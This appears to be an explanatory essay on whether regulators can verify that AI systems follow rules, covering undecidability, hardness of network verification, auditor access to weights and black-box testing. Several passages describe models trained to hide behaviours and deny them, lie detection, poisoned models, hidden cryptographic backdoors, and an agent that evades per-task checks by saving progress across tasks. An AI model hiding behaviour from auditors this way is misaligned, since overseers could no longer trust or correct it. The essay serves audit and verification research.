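A regulator could run a program for *T* steps in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it cannot affect anything outside, and block any disclosure. Any inspection of the code beforehand that is much faster than this on every program must sometimes give no answer or a wrong one.

Pérez-Acle wrote a version of the self-consulting program against each of eight checkers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that simulated its program for the whole limit was right every time. The other seven were wrong about their programs at every limit. They included one that simulated for half the limit, one that searched the code for the forbidden operation and one that tossed a coin.

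### How often a short test is enough

Ordinary programs are much easier to check. Pérez-Acle also measured how many violations a short trial run misses among the 2.2 million random programs mentioned earlier. An eight-step trial missed none of the unsafe four-instruction programs, but it missed 30.2% of the unsafe 24-instruction programs. At that length, 16 steps reduced the share missed to 2.9% and 32 steps reduced it to 0.2%. Longer programs need longer trials, but the median violation came between the second and sixth steps at every program length.

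Longer trials did not remove every error for the confidentiality rule, which resembles the lender's comparison rule. At every limit from 64 to 4,096 steps, the trial wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs, depending on program length. Pérez-Acle traced the errors that remained at the longest limits to programs that publish the same endless sequence for both values of the secret, but at different speeds. One run is ahead of the other wherever the trial stops, so the two records differ. A time limit therefore makes a rule decidable partly by changing it, and some systems that obey the original rule will fail the version with a limit.

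### Why exact verification of a network is hard

The budget theorem does not apply directly to the lender's network. Its proof needs a program that can run the checker inside itself, and a network with a fixed number of layers cannot run a calculation longer than its own. Networks are difficult to check because of the number of inputs.

Many networks are built from units called ReLUs, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying such networks exactly is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a polynomial-time method for solving any one of them would give a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP.

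A simplified version of the argument fits on the lender's form. It starts from 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that asks whether some setting of yes/no variables satisfies a list of clauses, each of which offers up to three alternatives. Let each variable be a box on the form, with 1 for ticked and 0 for empty, and take the clause "box 1 is ticked, or box 2 is empty, or box 3 is ticked". One unit can test it by computing

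> ReLU(1 − [*x*₁ + (1 − *x*₂) + *x*₃]),

which is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. Build one such unit for each clause, and let *V* be the sum of their outputs, which is the number of failed clauses. A last unit computes ReLU(1 − *V*), which is 1 exactly when every clause holds. If the lender's software publishes a bank statement whenever this last output is 1, the system breaks the never rule exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The regulator can read every weight in this network and still has to solve the puzzle.

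Even for a finite network, compliance may need a longer proof than a violation does. One application that triggers the disclosure proves a violation, and anyone can check it by running the network once. Nobody knows whether every compliant network has a comparably short proof of compliance.

### Transformers and recurrent networks

Language models use a design called the transformer. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies transformers that accept or reject texts, and asks whether a given transformer accepts any text at all. Checking many rules reduces to this question. For example, to verify that a transformer accepts only texts in which a certain key is always followed by a permitted value, one checks whether it accepts any text that breaks this pattern.

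The answer depends on what is bounded:

- With no limit on the length of the text, the question is undecidable for the transformers that theorists usually study. It stays undecidable if the precision of the arithmetic grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.
- With a limit of *n* tokens, it is decidable but NP-complete. If one measures the cost against the number of digits in *n* rather than *n* itself, it is complete for NEXPTIME, a far harder class.
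- With a fixed number of bits for every value, as on real hardware, it is decidable for texts of any length, because the codes that mark each token's position must eventually repeat. But it is NEXPTIME-hard, which Sälzer and colleagues describe as practically intractable.

Such questions can be hard even though a transformer is a fairly weak computer. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) showed that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, a single pass through a transformer with limited precision cannot solve 3-SAT in general. But the loan network above only checks one proposed solution to the puzzle at a time, while the regulator's question is hard because it covers all of them.

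Recurrent networks read their input step by step and carry an internal state forward. In the 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that such a network can simulate any computer program if its state can hold fractions of unlimited precision. The undecidability results therefore apply to a network of that kind. With fixed precision, a recurrent network has finitely many states, and the number of states doubles with each added bit.

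### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Although the problem is hard in the worst case, researchers have built tools that often solve it, and since 2020 they have compared them in a yearly competition. A typical task gives the tool a network that recognizes handwritten digits, one image and a number *ε*, and asks whether any change of up to *ε* in the pixels can alter the result. Under the 2026 rules, set out in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a correct answer earned 10 points, a timeout earned nothing and a wrong answer lost 150, so a tool did better to give up than to guess.

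The winner, α,β-CROWN, first calculates bounds on what each layer can output for all the permitted inputs at once. If the bounds on the final output rule out a violation, the proof is complete. If they are too loose, the tool splits the problem into cases, such as one where a particular ReLU passes its input on and one where it outputs zero, and calculates tighter bounds for each. Every split can double the number of cases, so the running time can still grow exponentially.

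The competition's benchmarks include VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, and a small transformer for images. The largest published language models have thousands of times as many weights as VGG-16. The tasks are also narrower than a regulator's rule, since a proof about small changes to one image does not cover any other image. Until 2026 the competition's standard format could not express a property that involves running the same network twice, as the lender's comparison rule does. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

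Rounding can also invalidate a proof. Many of these tools reason about exact real numbers, but the network runs on rounded ones, so a proof may fail for the real network when an output lies very close to a boundary. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers reran each claimed counterexample in one fixed software environment. This made the results reproducible, but a borderline case could still come out differently on other software.

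### A hypothesis that fell in October 2026

NP-completeness says little about how slow exact verification has to be. For sharper estimates, researchers often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT with *n* variables takes at least 2^(*εn*) steps for some constant *ε* > 0. On 26 October 2026, Aaronson (2026) reported in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category* that an OpenAI model had refuted it. Anthropic published a refutation too. Both companies' algorithms solve 3-SAT in about

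> 2^(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)

steps, ignoring a constant factor in the exponent. This exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*, so the hypothesis is false, and every lower bound that assumed it has lost its support.

The new algorithms are too slow to contradict an older and weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. In one form, it states that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(*n*^(1−*ε*)) steps for any constant *ε* > 0. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) prove in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that many of the old lower bounds hold under this assumption with a slightly smaller exponent. Their theorem covers any problem that 3-SAT can be translated into without growing much. The loan network is such a translation, since it needs only one unit per clause and one more at the end.

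| Claim about checkers that are always right | What it assumes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| For programs with time limit *T*, the worst case takes about *T* steps | Nothing unproved | Stands |
| For fixed-precision transformers, none runs in polynomial time | Nothing unproved | Stands |
| For ReLU networks, none runs in polynomial time | P ≠ NP | Open, as before |
| For ReLU networks of size *L*, none runs in time 2^(*o*(*L*)) | Exponential Time Hypothesis | No longer supported |
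| For ReLU networks of size *L*, none runs in time 2^(*L*^(1−*ε*)) | Satisfiability Hypothesis | Still plausible |

In the table, *o*(*L*) means any quantity that grows more slowly than every fixed fraction of *L*. The transformer result needs no assumption because mathematicians have long known that NEXPTIME contains problems that no polynomial-time method can solve. P ≠ NP is the conjecture that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but that no method can find quickly. It remains unproved, and Aaronson noted that it was not among the hundreds of results OpenAI had released earlier in October. A proof that P = NP would make exact verification of ReLU networks feasible if it gave a practical algorithm.

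The new algorithms do not help a regulator who wants to verify a network today. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) calculates how large a puzzle has to be before Anthropic's method beats the best earlier ones. Even after several improvements, the estimate for general 3-SAT is about 2^(8.6 billion) variables. The theoretical gain also does not automatically extend to other problems. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) notes that the gain is lost if translating a problem of size *n* into 3-SAT takes even *n* log *n* variables. A translated network needs variables for the bits of every intermediate result as well as for its inputs.

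### Real numbers and the EU AI Act

Some researchers argue that the limits do apply to neural networks, because the tasks people give them involve continuous quantities. In *A Computability Approach to Legal Requirements of the EU AI Act*, Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2024) treat inputs and weights as real numbers with unlimited digits and find two kinds of failure.

The first concerns classification. No algorithm can classify every input correctly if two of the classes come arbitrarily close to each other. Suppose the lender should approve incomes of at least 30,000 euros, and a computer receives the income as a series of ever closer approximations. If the income is exactly 30,000, the computer must decide after finitely many approximations. An income very slightly below 30,000 could have produced the same approximations, so it would get the same decision, which is wrong for one of the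 two incomes.

The other failure concerns learning. For any learning algorithm and any fixed number of examples, there is a network that the algorithm cannot reconstruct from that many of the network's input-output pairs, however well they are chosen. Boche and colleagues conclude that legal requirements such as transparency and a right to explanation may be impossible to satisfy on digital hardware in such settings.

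Both failures disappear under quantization, which rounds every number to one of a fixed set of values. A classification task with finitely many possible inputs is always computable, because a program can store the right answer for each. For networks with whole-number weights and a known layout, some algorithm can reproduce any network's behaviour exactly from a suitable set of examples. These results don't show whether the rounded task faithfully represents the original.

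Boche and colleagues stress that their negative results depend heavily on how one describes the task, and that they use a strict notion of trustworthiness, which requires verifiably correct results and is harder to meet in practice than looser notions. The results are a weak obstacle for the lender's regulator, because banks record incomes in whole cents and the regulator is asking whether a particular program follows a rule. That question can have a definite answer even if no program could perform the idealized task perfectly. But the stored table of answers is no more practical than trying every input, since it would have 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ entries for prompts of 1,000 tokens.

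### Agents with tools and growing memory

The discussion of finite networks so far covers only the network itself. An AI agent is a network connected to tools, which may let it write and run programs and save and reread files. The network still has finitely many possible responses to its current input, but it may create an unlimited sequence of new inputs for itself. It then acts as a processor, with the files as its memory. Such an agent could write and run the program from the halting argument, which discloses a bank statement only if some other computation ends.

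Pérez-Acle suggests three questions for telling whether the undecidability theorems apply to an agent that submits code:

1. Can its programming language express any computation, with no fixed limit on running time?
2. Does the rule concern what the code does, rather than how it reads?
3. Must every verdict rest on evidence that a machine can check?

If all three answers are yes, the theorems apply. All three can be yes for a model that is allowed to run its own scripts on the lender's servers, but the first is no for a model that only scores loan forms.

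Those servers are finite too, but a one-terabyte disk holds 8 trillion bits, so a program could run for up to 2^(8 trillion) steps before it had to repeat itself, and the lender can always buy another disk. A limit on running time is more useful. The Ethereum blockchain, for example, charges each transaction's computation against a fixed budget, so every transaction ends.

A limit on each task may not be enough if the agent keeps its files between tasks. It could run another program for a thousand steps a day, save its progress every evening and disclose a bank statement on the day the program halts. The regulator could run a copy from today's files to decide whether the agent will disclose anything during today's task, but deciding whether it ever will is again the halting problem.

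## What does reading the code add to asking questions?

Suppose the lender keeps its source code secret but gives the regulator a faithful interface and allows unlimited questions. Logicians studied a version of this situation in the 1950s. They compared two machines that check whether a function has a given property. The function could be the one that maps loan applications to decisions. One machine gets a program that computes the function. The other gets the function's table of inputs and outputs, which may be infinitely long, so at any moment the machine has read only part of it.

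Hoyrup and Rojas (2014), in *On the information carried by programs about the objects they compute*, collect the classical results in a table. In the lender's terms, it looks like this:

| Systems considered | Deciding a behavioural rule | Confirming a behavioural rule |
|---|---|---|
| May leave some applications unanswered | Code adds nothing (Rice) | Code adds nothing (Rice and Shapiro) |
| Answer every application | Code adds nothing (Kreisel, Lacombe and Shoenfield; Ceitin) | Code adds something (Friedberg) |

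The top row follows from results already described. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every such system whether it follows a given non-trivial behavioural rule, even with the code. By asking questions, a regulator can collect the same finite records that would confirm from the code that a system follows a rule.

The bottom row covers systems that always answer. If one procedure can decide a rule by reading the code of any such system, another can decide it by asking finitely many questions. For example, both methods can decide "Approve application 17", but neither can decide the comparison rule if the number of possible applications is unlimited. The theorem holds only when the class includes every program that always answers. Hoyrup's talk on the same work, *On the information carried by programs about the objects they compute*, describes rules that code does help to decide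 when all the systems come from a restricted language in which every program always stops.

### A rule that only the code can confirm

In 1958, Richard Friedberg found the exception shown in the bottom right of the table. Hoyrup explains it with compressible numbers. A number is compressible if a program shorter than its binary digits can print it. For example, 10¹⁰⁰ has 333 binary digits, but the 14-character program "print(10**100)" takes up only 112 bits. Infinitely many numbers are not compressible.

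Suppose the applications are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the rule is that the lender must either approve everyone or make its first refusal on an application with a compressible number. A regulator that can only ask questions cannot confirm compliance even after a million approvals in a row, because the first refusal might still come on an application whose number is not compressible.

Suppose the regulator now has the program, which is *L* bits long. Adding the short instruction "print the number of the first application that this program refuses" gives a program that prints that number. The number is therefore compressible if the first refusal comes later than about application 2*ᴸ*. So the regulator runs the program on roughly the first 2*ᴸ* applications. If the program refuses none of them, the system obeys the rule. If the program refuses one, the regulator searches for a short program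 that prints that application's number, and will eventually find one if the number is compressible.

No regulator would write this rule, and even a program of 1,000 bits would take about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ runs to check. But the example shows that the regulator needed the code only to learn the program's length. It also needed the system's answers, which it could have got by asking.

### What a program reveals beyond its answers

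Hoyrup and Rojas prove that the length is all the code ever adds when the task is to confirm a behavioural rule. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Their theorem, in the terms used here, is:

A behavioural rule can be confirmed from a system's code if and only if it can be confirmed from the system's answers together with any upper bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of what the system computes, which is the length of the shortest program that computes the same thing.

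If a lender truthfully disclosed only that its program fits in ten megabytes, the regulator could therefore, in principle, confirm by asking questions everything it could confirm by reading the code.

The reason is that a bound on length leaves only finitely many programs that the system could be. Hoyrup sketches the argument for a rule that is satisfied by approving everyone. Let *M* be a checker that confirms the rule by reading code, and let *g* be any program. Build a program *p* that handles application number *t* as follows:

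1. It runs *M* on *p*'s own code for *t* steps.
2. If *M* has not accepted *p* by then, *p* approves the application.
3. If *M* has accepted *p*, then *p* does whatever *g* would do.

If *M* never accepted *p*, then *p* would approve everyone and so obey the rule. But *M* accepts every program that obeys the rule, so it must eventually accept *p*. Suppose it does so after *n* steps. If *g* approves all applications up to number *n*, then *p* and *g* make the same decision on every application. *M* accepts only programs that obey the rule, so *p* obeys it, and therefore *g* does too.

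Every program *g* thus has a number *n* such that approvals up to *n* are enough to prove compliance. A regulator without the code doesn't know which *g* it faces. But if it has a bound on the length, it can calculate *n* for every program within the bound and use the largest. (For machines with finitely many internal states, a bound on that number plays a similar role and makes complete testing possible.)

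The theorem also holds for several weaker kinds of verdict, but not for every task. Hoyrup and Rojas show that answers and a bound on the program's size are not generally enough to reconstruct the program. They also construct tasks, with outputs more complicated than yes or no, for which the code is more useful than the answers and the size bound.

### The Black-Box Hypothesis

The theorems above ignore how long a check takes. If the lender's form has *n* yes/no boxes, a regulator can check compliance with any behavioural rule by submitting all 2ⁿ possible applications, so whether reading the code is faster matters more than whether the check is possible at all. Computer scientists study this with circuits, which are fixed arrangements of logic gates that turn *n* yes/no inputs into one yes/no output.

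In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues conjectured that a circuit offers no great advantage over questions. Chapman and Williams (2021), in *Black-Box Hypotheses and Lower Bounds*, give a formal statement of the conjecture, which amounts to this:

> If a randomized algorithm can decide a behavioural property in polynomial time by reading the circuit, then another can decide it in polynomial time from queries and the circuit's size.

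This is the Black-Box Hypothesis. As in the theorem of Hoyrup and Rojas, the questioner also gets a size bound.

If the hypothesis is true, then P ≠ NP. To see why, suppose the lender's system might disclose a bank statement on exactly one of the 2ⁿ applications. Someone who can only ask questions needs to ask a number proportional to 2ⁿ, even with randomization. Someone who has the circuit needs to solve Circuit-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any input makes a given circuit output yes. Under the hypothesis, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve this problem either.

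Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues (2017), in *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?*, asked what would follow if the hypothesis were false. They conjecture that it is false exactly when Circuit-SAT is easy, and they prove part of this. Their main theorem concerns properties that are easy to decide from the circuit but very sensitive for some system with a fairly small circuit. Very sensitive means that changing any one of exponentially many of the system's answers would change the verdict. "Never disclose" is sensitive in this way for a system that discloses nothing, because a single disclosure on any application would break the rule.

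A fast checker for such a property can be turned into a solver for Circuit-SAT. Given a circuit *C*, a standard randomized method produces a short list of circuits. If *C* outputs yes on some input, then with probability at least one half, some circuit on the list outputs yes on exactly one input. If *C* never outputs yes, no circuit on the list does either. The solver moves that one input to a random position and combines the circuit with the sensitive system, so that the system's answer flips only at that position. If the checker's verdict changes, *C* outputs yes on some input. Impagliazzo and colleagues increase the chance of success and conclude that circuits of size 2^(*o*(*n*)) would solve Circuit-SAT for every circuit with *n* inputs and up to 2^(*o*(*n*)) gates.

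The consequence is stronger for symmetric properties, which depend only on how many inputs get a yes, such as "approve at least half of all possible applications." If a fast algorithm could decide even one non-trivial symmetric property exactly from the circuit, polynomial-size circuits could solve Circuit-SAT. A regulator can avoid this difficulty by accepting an estimate. Querying the system on a random sample of applications gives the approval rate to within a percentage point or two, without reading the code.

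Researchers have settled some variants of the hypothesis. It is false for read-once branching programs, a very simple kind of program, because an algorithm can find out whether one ever outputs yes by tracing paths through a diagram. Barak and colleagues showed that a version where the checker only has to be right on certain circuits is false if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. Chapman and Williams proved the hypothesis for some checkers with very limited computing power, but described the original as a major open problem.

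### What the 3-SAT algorithms of 2026 change

The algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 weaken one reason for believing the Black-Box Hypothesis. Impagliazzo and colleagues offered their theorem as evidence that the Black-Box Hypothesis would be hard to disprove, partly because a strong counterexample would refute the nonuniform version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which allows a different circuit for each input length. The new algorithms refute that version too, so this consequence is no longer a reason to doubt that such a counterexample exists. They do not settle the Black-Box Hypothesis itself, because it concerns polynomial time and they are much slower than that.

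However, a strong counterexample would imply more than the new algorithms achieve. Translating a circuit into 3-SAT usually gives each gate its own variable, so a circuit with *n* inputs and *s* gates becomes a puzzle with about *n* + *s* variables. If *s* is a fixed multiple of *n*, the new algorithms eventually beat trying all 2ⁿ inputs. If *s* is *n*², their exponent grows almost as fast as *n*², and trying every input is far faster. The theorem's conclusion covers circuits with many more gates than that, so a faster algorithm for 3-SAT does not automatically give a fast one for Circuit-SAT.

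### Should auditors get the weights?

These results concern methods that must be right about every system, but an auditor usually has only one to judge. The auditor may be able to give a short proof of compliance from that system's code, for example by showing that it has no instruction that reads the protected box. Without further assumptions, no finite number of questions would be enough to prove this. A neural network is harder to read this way, so researchers disagree about how much an auditor gains from its weights.

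Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that the gain is large, for three main reasons:

- *Stronger attacks.* With the weights, an auditor can calculate how the output changes with each small change to the input, and follow those changes to an input that makes the model fail. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running such a search on open models and then trying the results on the closed ones.
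- *Evidence of absence.* An auditor may worry that a model flatters users by agreeing with their politics. Questions can only turn up examples. But if no classifier can tell from the model's internal activity whether a user is conservative or liberal, the model is unlikely to treat the two differently.
- *Retraining.* A small number of new training examples can bring back harmful abilities that a developer had trained the model to suppress.

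The evidence on attacks partly weakens the case for giving auditors the weights, since the attacks worked on closed models whose weights the attackers never had. Retraining shows what a modified model could do. That matters if weights leak or customers may retrain the model, but less to a regulator judging the deployed one. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have documentation, training data and the results of internal tests, which they call outside-the-box access. To limit leaks, they suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or run analyses through an interface that doesn't let them copy the weights.

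Cen and Alur consider the minimum access an audit needs. They compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the model's design without its weights, and the trained model. The first three can lead to many different models, so none of them establishes how the finished one behaves. They can still reveal problems. Around 2017, for example, Facebook's ranking algorithm gave reactions such as the angry face five times as much weight as likes, which spread misinformation and toxic posts, and the company did not detect the problem until 2019. But only access to the trained model lets an auditor observe the behavior the public will encounter, and black-box access is the weakest form of that access. Black-box access also protects trade secrets better than deeper access does, and the same test still works after the developer changes the model's design.

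Cen and Alur call black-box access necessary but not sufficient, because it can't reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. They think auditors should treat the audit as a statistical test and decide what else they need by asking what evidence the test requires. New York City's law on hiring software, for example, concerns differences in selection rates. If the auditor knows which applicants to test, it is not clear that anything beyond black-box access would help. Casper and colleagues are mostly concerned with rare failures and hidden abilities, so the two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

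### Audits that compared both kinds of access

Later experiments support this division by task. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much access the networks had to the audited model. Cen is also an author of the argument for black-box access as a minimum.

Access to internals barely improved estimates of the gap in average predictions between two groups. It reduced the average error by 0.01 to 0.03, whereas going from 4 queries to 100 reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for the larger auditors. This is expected, because the gap is defined by the outputs.

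Seeing the model's internals helped much more when the developer sometimes replied with the model's answer to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored detection on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Auditors that saw only yes/no predictions scored about 0.5 however many queries they had, and scores rose as auditors saw more of the network's layers. The audited models were small classifiers with five inputs.

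The third task was to detect lies told by four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. With access to one internal layer and 100 transcripts, the auditors scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 they reached with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers. Further layers added little. But auditors with full access averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on and only 0.67 on new kinds. On some new kinds, access to internals lowered the score, perhaps because the auditors had learned details specific to the original lies.

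Two experiments with hidden behaviours suggest different answers. In one, a 2025 auditing game cited by Goyal and colleagues, a team with a language model's weights and training data discovered the model's hidden objective, while a team with only API access did not. The successful team had both the weights and the data, so the game can't show how much the weights contributed.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gave an AI investigator 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to deny it. With ordinary chat, the investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool had a second model write many varied texts for the audited model to continue. It raised the success rate to 58.0% without using the weights. Tools that used the models' internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% in one group of models but made almost no difference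 in another.

The weights may still contain much useful information. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator often ignored good evidence or failed to draw the right conclusion from it. Their best "black-box" tool also bypassed the usual chat format, which a user can't do from an ordinary chat page.

In two studies of medical prediction models, querying the model worked as well as reading its weights. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted relationships in small networks trained on simulated patients and asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to find them. When Astra could run calculations, it succeeded in all 39 runs, on networks of up to 38,401 weights, and did as well with predictions alone as with the weights. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) used models trained on data from a real stroke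 trial. With queries alone, Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. It also reported many other problems, and 60% of the reports that could be checked failed the check, mostly because the effects were real but small.

Flaws like these are easy to find by asking questions. The under-predicted subgroups in the stroke models each contained 6% to 13% of patients, so a random sample of a hundred patients would almost certainly include some of these patients. But a loan system that disclosed data on one application in a trillion would pass the same kind of audit.

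### Reading the weights themselves

To find a trigger that rare, an auditor would have to work out from the weights what the network does on inputs nobody has tried. By late 2026, AI models could do this for some small networks. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, had Astra write a network that plays the video game Breakout. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, each translated the network back into ordinary code without running it, and both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. But Astra had written this network by turning a plan into weights, and only 815 of its 20,486 weights were nonzero. On networks trained on new games, Astra recovered where things were on the board but mostly missed how the game worked.

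Networks get harder to read as they grow. Without tools, Astra always found the relationships that Liu and Yang had planted in 353-weight networks. At 3,457 weights, it found one type of relationship in only one of three runs under the standard instructions. Some apparent successes may come from recognizing familiar patterns. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), Opus 5.5 correctly named a standard image collection as the training data of some networks, but gave the same answer for networks trained on pictures of fast food.

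The difficulty seems to lie in following the calculation, not in seeing the weights. *Weight Oracles* (2026) describes training a language model to predict the output of toy transformers from their weights. Its accuracy first stalled at 45%, which a classifier could reach while ignoring a whole block of the weights. It reached 99% only after the researchers split the calculation into separate steps.

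Goworek and colleagues also tested whether Astra could spot deliberate tampering. Reading the weights as plain text, it picked out a small language model that had been poisoned during training in 10 of 10 runs, and one poisoned afterwards in 7 of 10. It never found the trigger or described the malicious behaviour. If the weights a regulator received were those of the deployed system, it could use such a warning to decide which systems to examine further, but not to establish which rule a system breaks. Cryptographic constructions can hide a behaviour so well that even someone who reads every weight cannot feasibly find it.

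## How much can questions settle if every answer is honest?

Suppose the lender keeps its code to itself but provides a faithful interface, so the regulator gets the same answers an ordinary applicant would. The regulator then asks finitely many questions. If the system always gives the same output for the same input and remembers nothing between applications, the answers can establish the following:

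| Rule | What the answers can prove | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Never disclose data | A violation, from one disclosure | Compliance, until the regulator has tried every input |
| Decide alike when the protected attribute is swapped | A violation, from one mismatched pair | Compliance, until the regulator has tried every pair |
| Eventually answer every applicant | That particular applicants got an answer | Whether an applicant who is still waiting ever will |
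| Keep approval rates close | The approval gap, within a margin of error | Compliance, if the gap is too close to the limit |

The regulator can settle more if it knows a limit on the system's size or will accept a statistical verdict. A size limit is particularly useful for systems with memory.

### Checking a system that remembers

A loan website may respond differently to "check status" depending on what the applicant did before, so the regulator has to test sequences of inputs. Engineers often describe such a system as a machine with finitely many internal states. Each input produces an output and moves the machine to its next state.

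Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis (1999), in *Black Box Checking*, showed how to check a rule on a machine like this from outside. They assume that the tester:

- knows an upper limit *n* on the number of states
- can reset the machine to its starting state
- knows all *p* possible inputs
- faces a deterministic machine, in which the current state and the input fix what happens next.

The procedure combines learning with testing:

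1. Try some input sequences and build a model that fits the answers.
2. Check the model against the rule. This is quick, because the tester can see the whole model.
3. If the model breaks the rule, try the offending sequence on the real system. If the system breaks the rule too, report a violation. Otherwise the model is wrong, so use the sequence to correct it and return to step 2.
4. If the model obeys the rule, test whether a system with up to *n* states could still differ from it. If a test exposes a difference, correct the model and return to step 2. If none does, report that the system obeys the rule.

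Every correction adds at least one state to the model, so the procedure must end.

The size limit even makes it possible to prove that an applicant will wait forever. Suppose the system has at most seven states, and the regulator asks for an application's status seven times and gets "pending" each time. Counting the state it started in, the system has passed through eight states, so at least one has come up twice. The system is therefore repeating itself and will reply "pending" however often the applicant asks. (If the system also reacts to the calendar, the regulator has to treat each passing day as an input.)

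### The combination lock

In the worst case, every method of black-box checking takes a very long time. Peled and colleagues prove this with a machine that works like a combination lock. In each state except the last, one input moves the machine forward and every other input sends it back to the start. Suppose the lender's system is such a machine and discloses a bank statement only when it reaches the last state.

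With *n* states, the combination is *n* − 1 inputs long, so there are *p*^(*n*−1) possible combinations. If a regulator tests a harmless system and declares it compliant after fewer than *p*^(*n*−1) inputs, at least one combination never came up, because each input completes at most one block of *n* − 1 consecutive inputs. A lock with that combination would have given the same answers, and the regulator would have wrongly cleared it. A method that is always right therefore needs on the order of *p*^(*n*−1) steps.

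For 10 inputs and 7 states, that is 10⁶, or a million steps. The simplest method is to try each of the million six-input combinations, resetting the system before each one. At one input per second, this takes about 69 days. With 12 states, it would take about 35,000 years.

This result doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture such as P ≠ NP, because the difficulty is in finding out what the machine is. A regulator with a diagram of the lock could read off the combination. An employee who knew the combination could prove the violation to the regulator with six inputs.

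Peled and colleagues show that a test of manageable length will almost always find the violation in a randomly wired machine that breaks the rule. But a company that wants to hide a violation can build a lock, a machine that breaks the rule only after one long, specific sequence of inputs.

A loose size limit also makes it expensive to clear a compliant system. If the system really has *l* states, the final round of testing takes time on the order of

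> *l*³ · *p*^(*n*−*l*+1).

With 10 inputs, each unnecessary state in the limit multiplies this work by ten. A limit derived from the length of the lender's program could be far too high to use.

### Testing without a size limit

If the regulator has no size limit, it can run the same procedure until time runs out. If it finds no disclosure, it can conclude only that the system either complies or is too complex for a violation to have shown up yet.

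The eventual rule is harder to settle. After *r* "pending" replies in a row, either the applicant will wait forever or the system has more than *r* states, and the regulator can't tell which. Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) left eventual rules out of their evaluation in *Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking* for this reason. They note that a guessed limit is dangerous if it is too low and inefficient if it is too high.

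The method is good at finding violations, even though it can't guarantee compliance. *Model Learning* (Vaandrager, 2017) describes a Lego robot that pressed the keys of a card reader for internet banking while a program learned how the reader worked. The learned model had only four states and revealed a security flaw. A model of the newer version had three states and no such flaw.

Pellen and colleagues tested black-box checking on 77 models that earlier projects had learned from real network software and industrial controllers. These models had 310 known violations of never rules. Over 50 runs with different random choices, the method found 304 of the violations at least once, and an average run found 278. For the 118 violations where the researchers could make the comparison, black-box checking needed on average 3% as many queries as learning the whole system before checking any rule. One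 controller had 3,966 states, but models with about 14 states were enough to show that it broke five rules.

Black-box checking also did better than ordinary testing based on the rules alone. It found all 48 violations in the comparison, while ordinary testing found 32 with ten times as many tests. But the researchers had picked violations that black-box checking could find with fairly little effort, so the comparison favours it.

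Clearing a system of the remaining rules took, on average, 92% as many queries as learning the whole system. A regulator would need more queries than Pellen and colleagues did. They were simulating the system from a known model, so they could see when the learned model matched it and end the run. A regulator without that known model would have to keep testing.

A language model fits the assumptions badly. Vaandrager put the practical limit at about 100 possible inputs, and the 2026 benchmarks had up to 200, but a free-text box accepts an astronomical number of prompts. Testers can reduce the number of inputs with a translator that turns an abstract input, such as "submit a valid application", into an actual message. The verdict then covers only the messages that the translator sends. Many chatbots are also not deterministic, because they generate words partly at random. A chatbot that keeps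 memories between conversations may have no reset.

### What a clean random test shows

Random sampling needs no limit on the system's size. Suppose the regulator draws *N* applications independently from some distribution, submits each in a fresh session and sees no disclosure. Let *q* be the probability that an application drawn this way triggers one. The chance of a clean test is then (1 − *q*)^*N*. To find the highest rate that a clean test leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

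> (1 − *q*)^*N* = 0.05, so *q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*N*) ≈ −ln(0.05)/*N* ≈ 3/*N*.

If the true rate were above 3/*N*, the test would have had at least a 95% chance of catching a violation. The regulator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 3/*N*. The probability that this particular lender's rate is that low also depends on how common bad systems are, so it may not be 95%.

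After 1,000 clean answers, the limit is 0.3%. The same calculation works for the comparison rule if the regulator samples matched pairs and counts mismatches.

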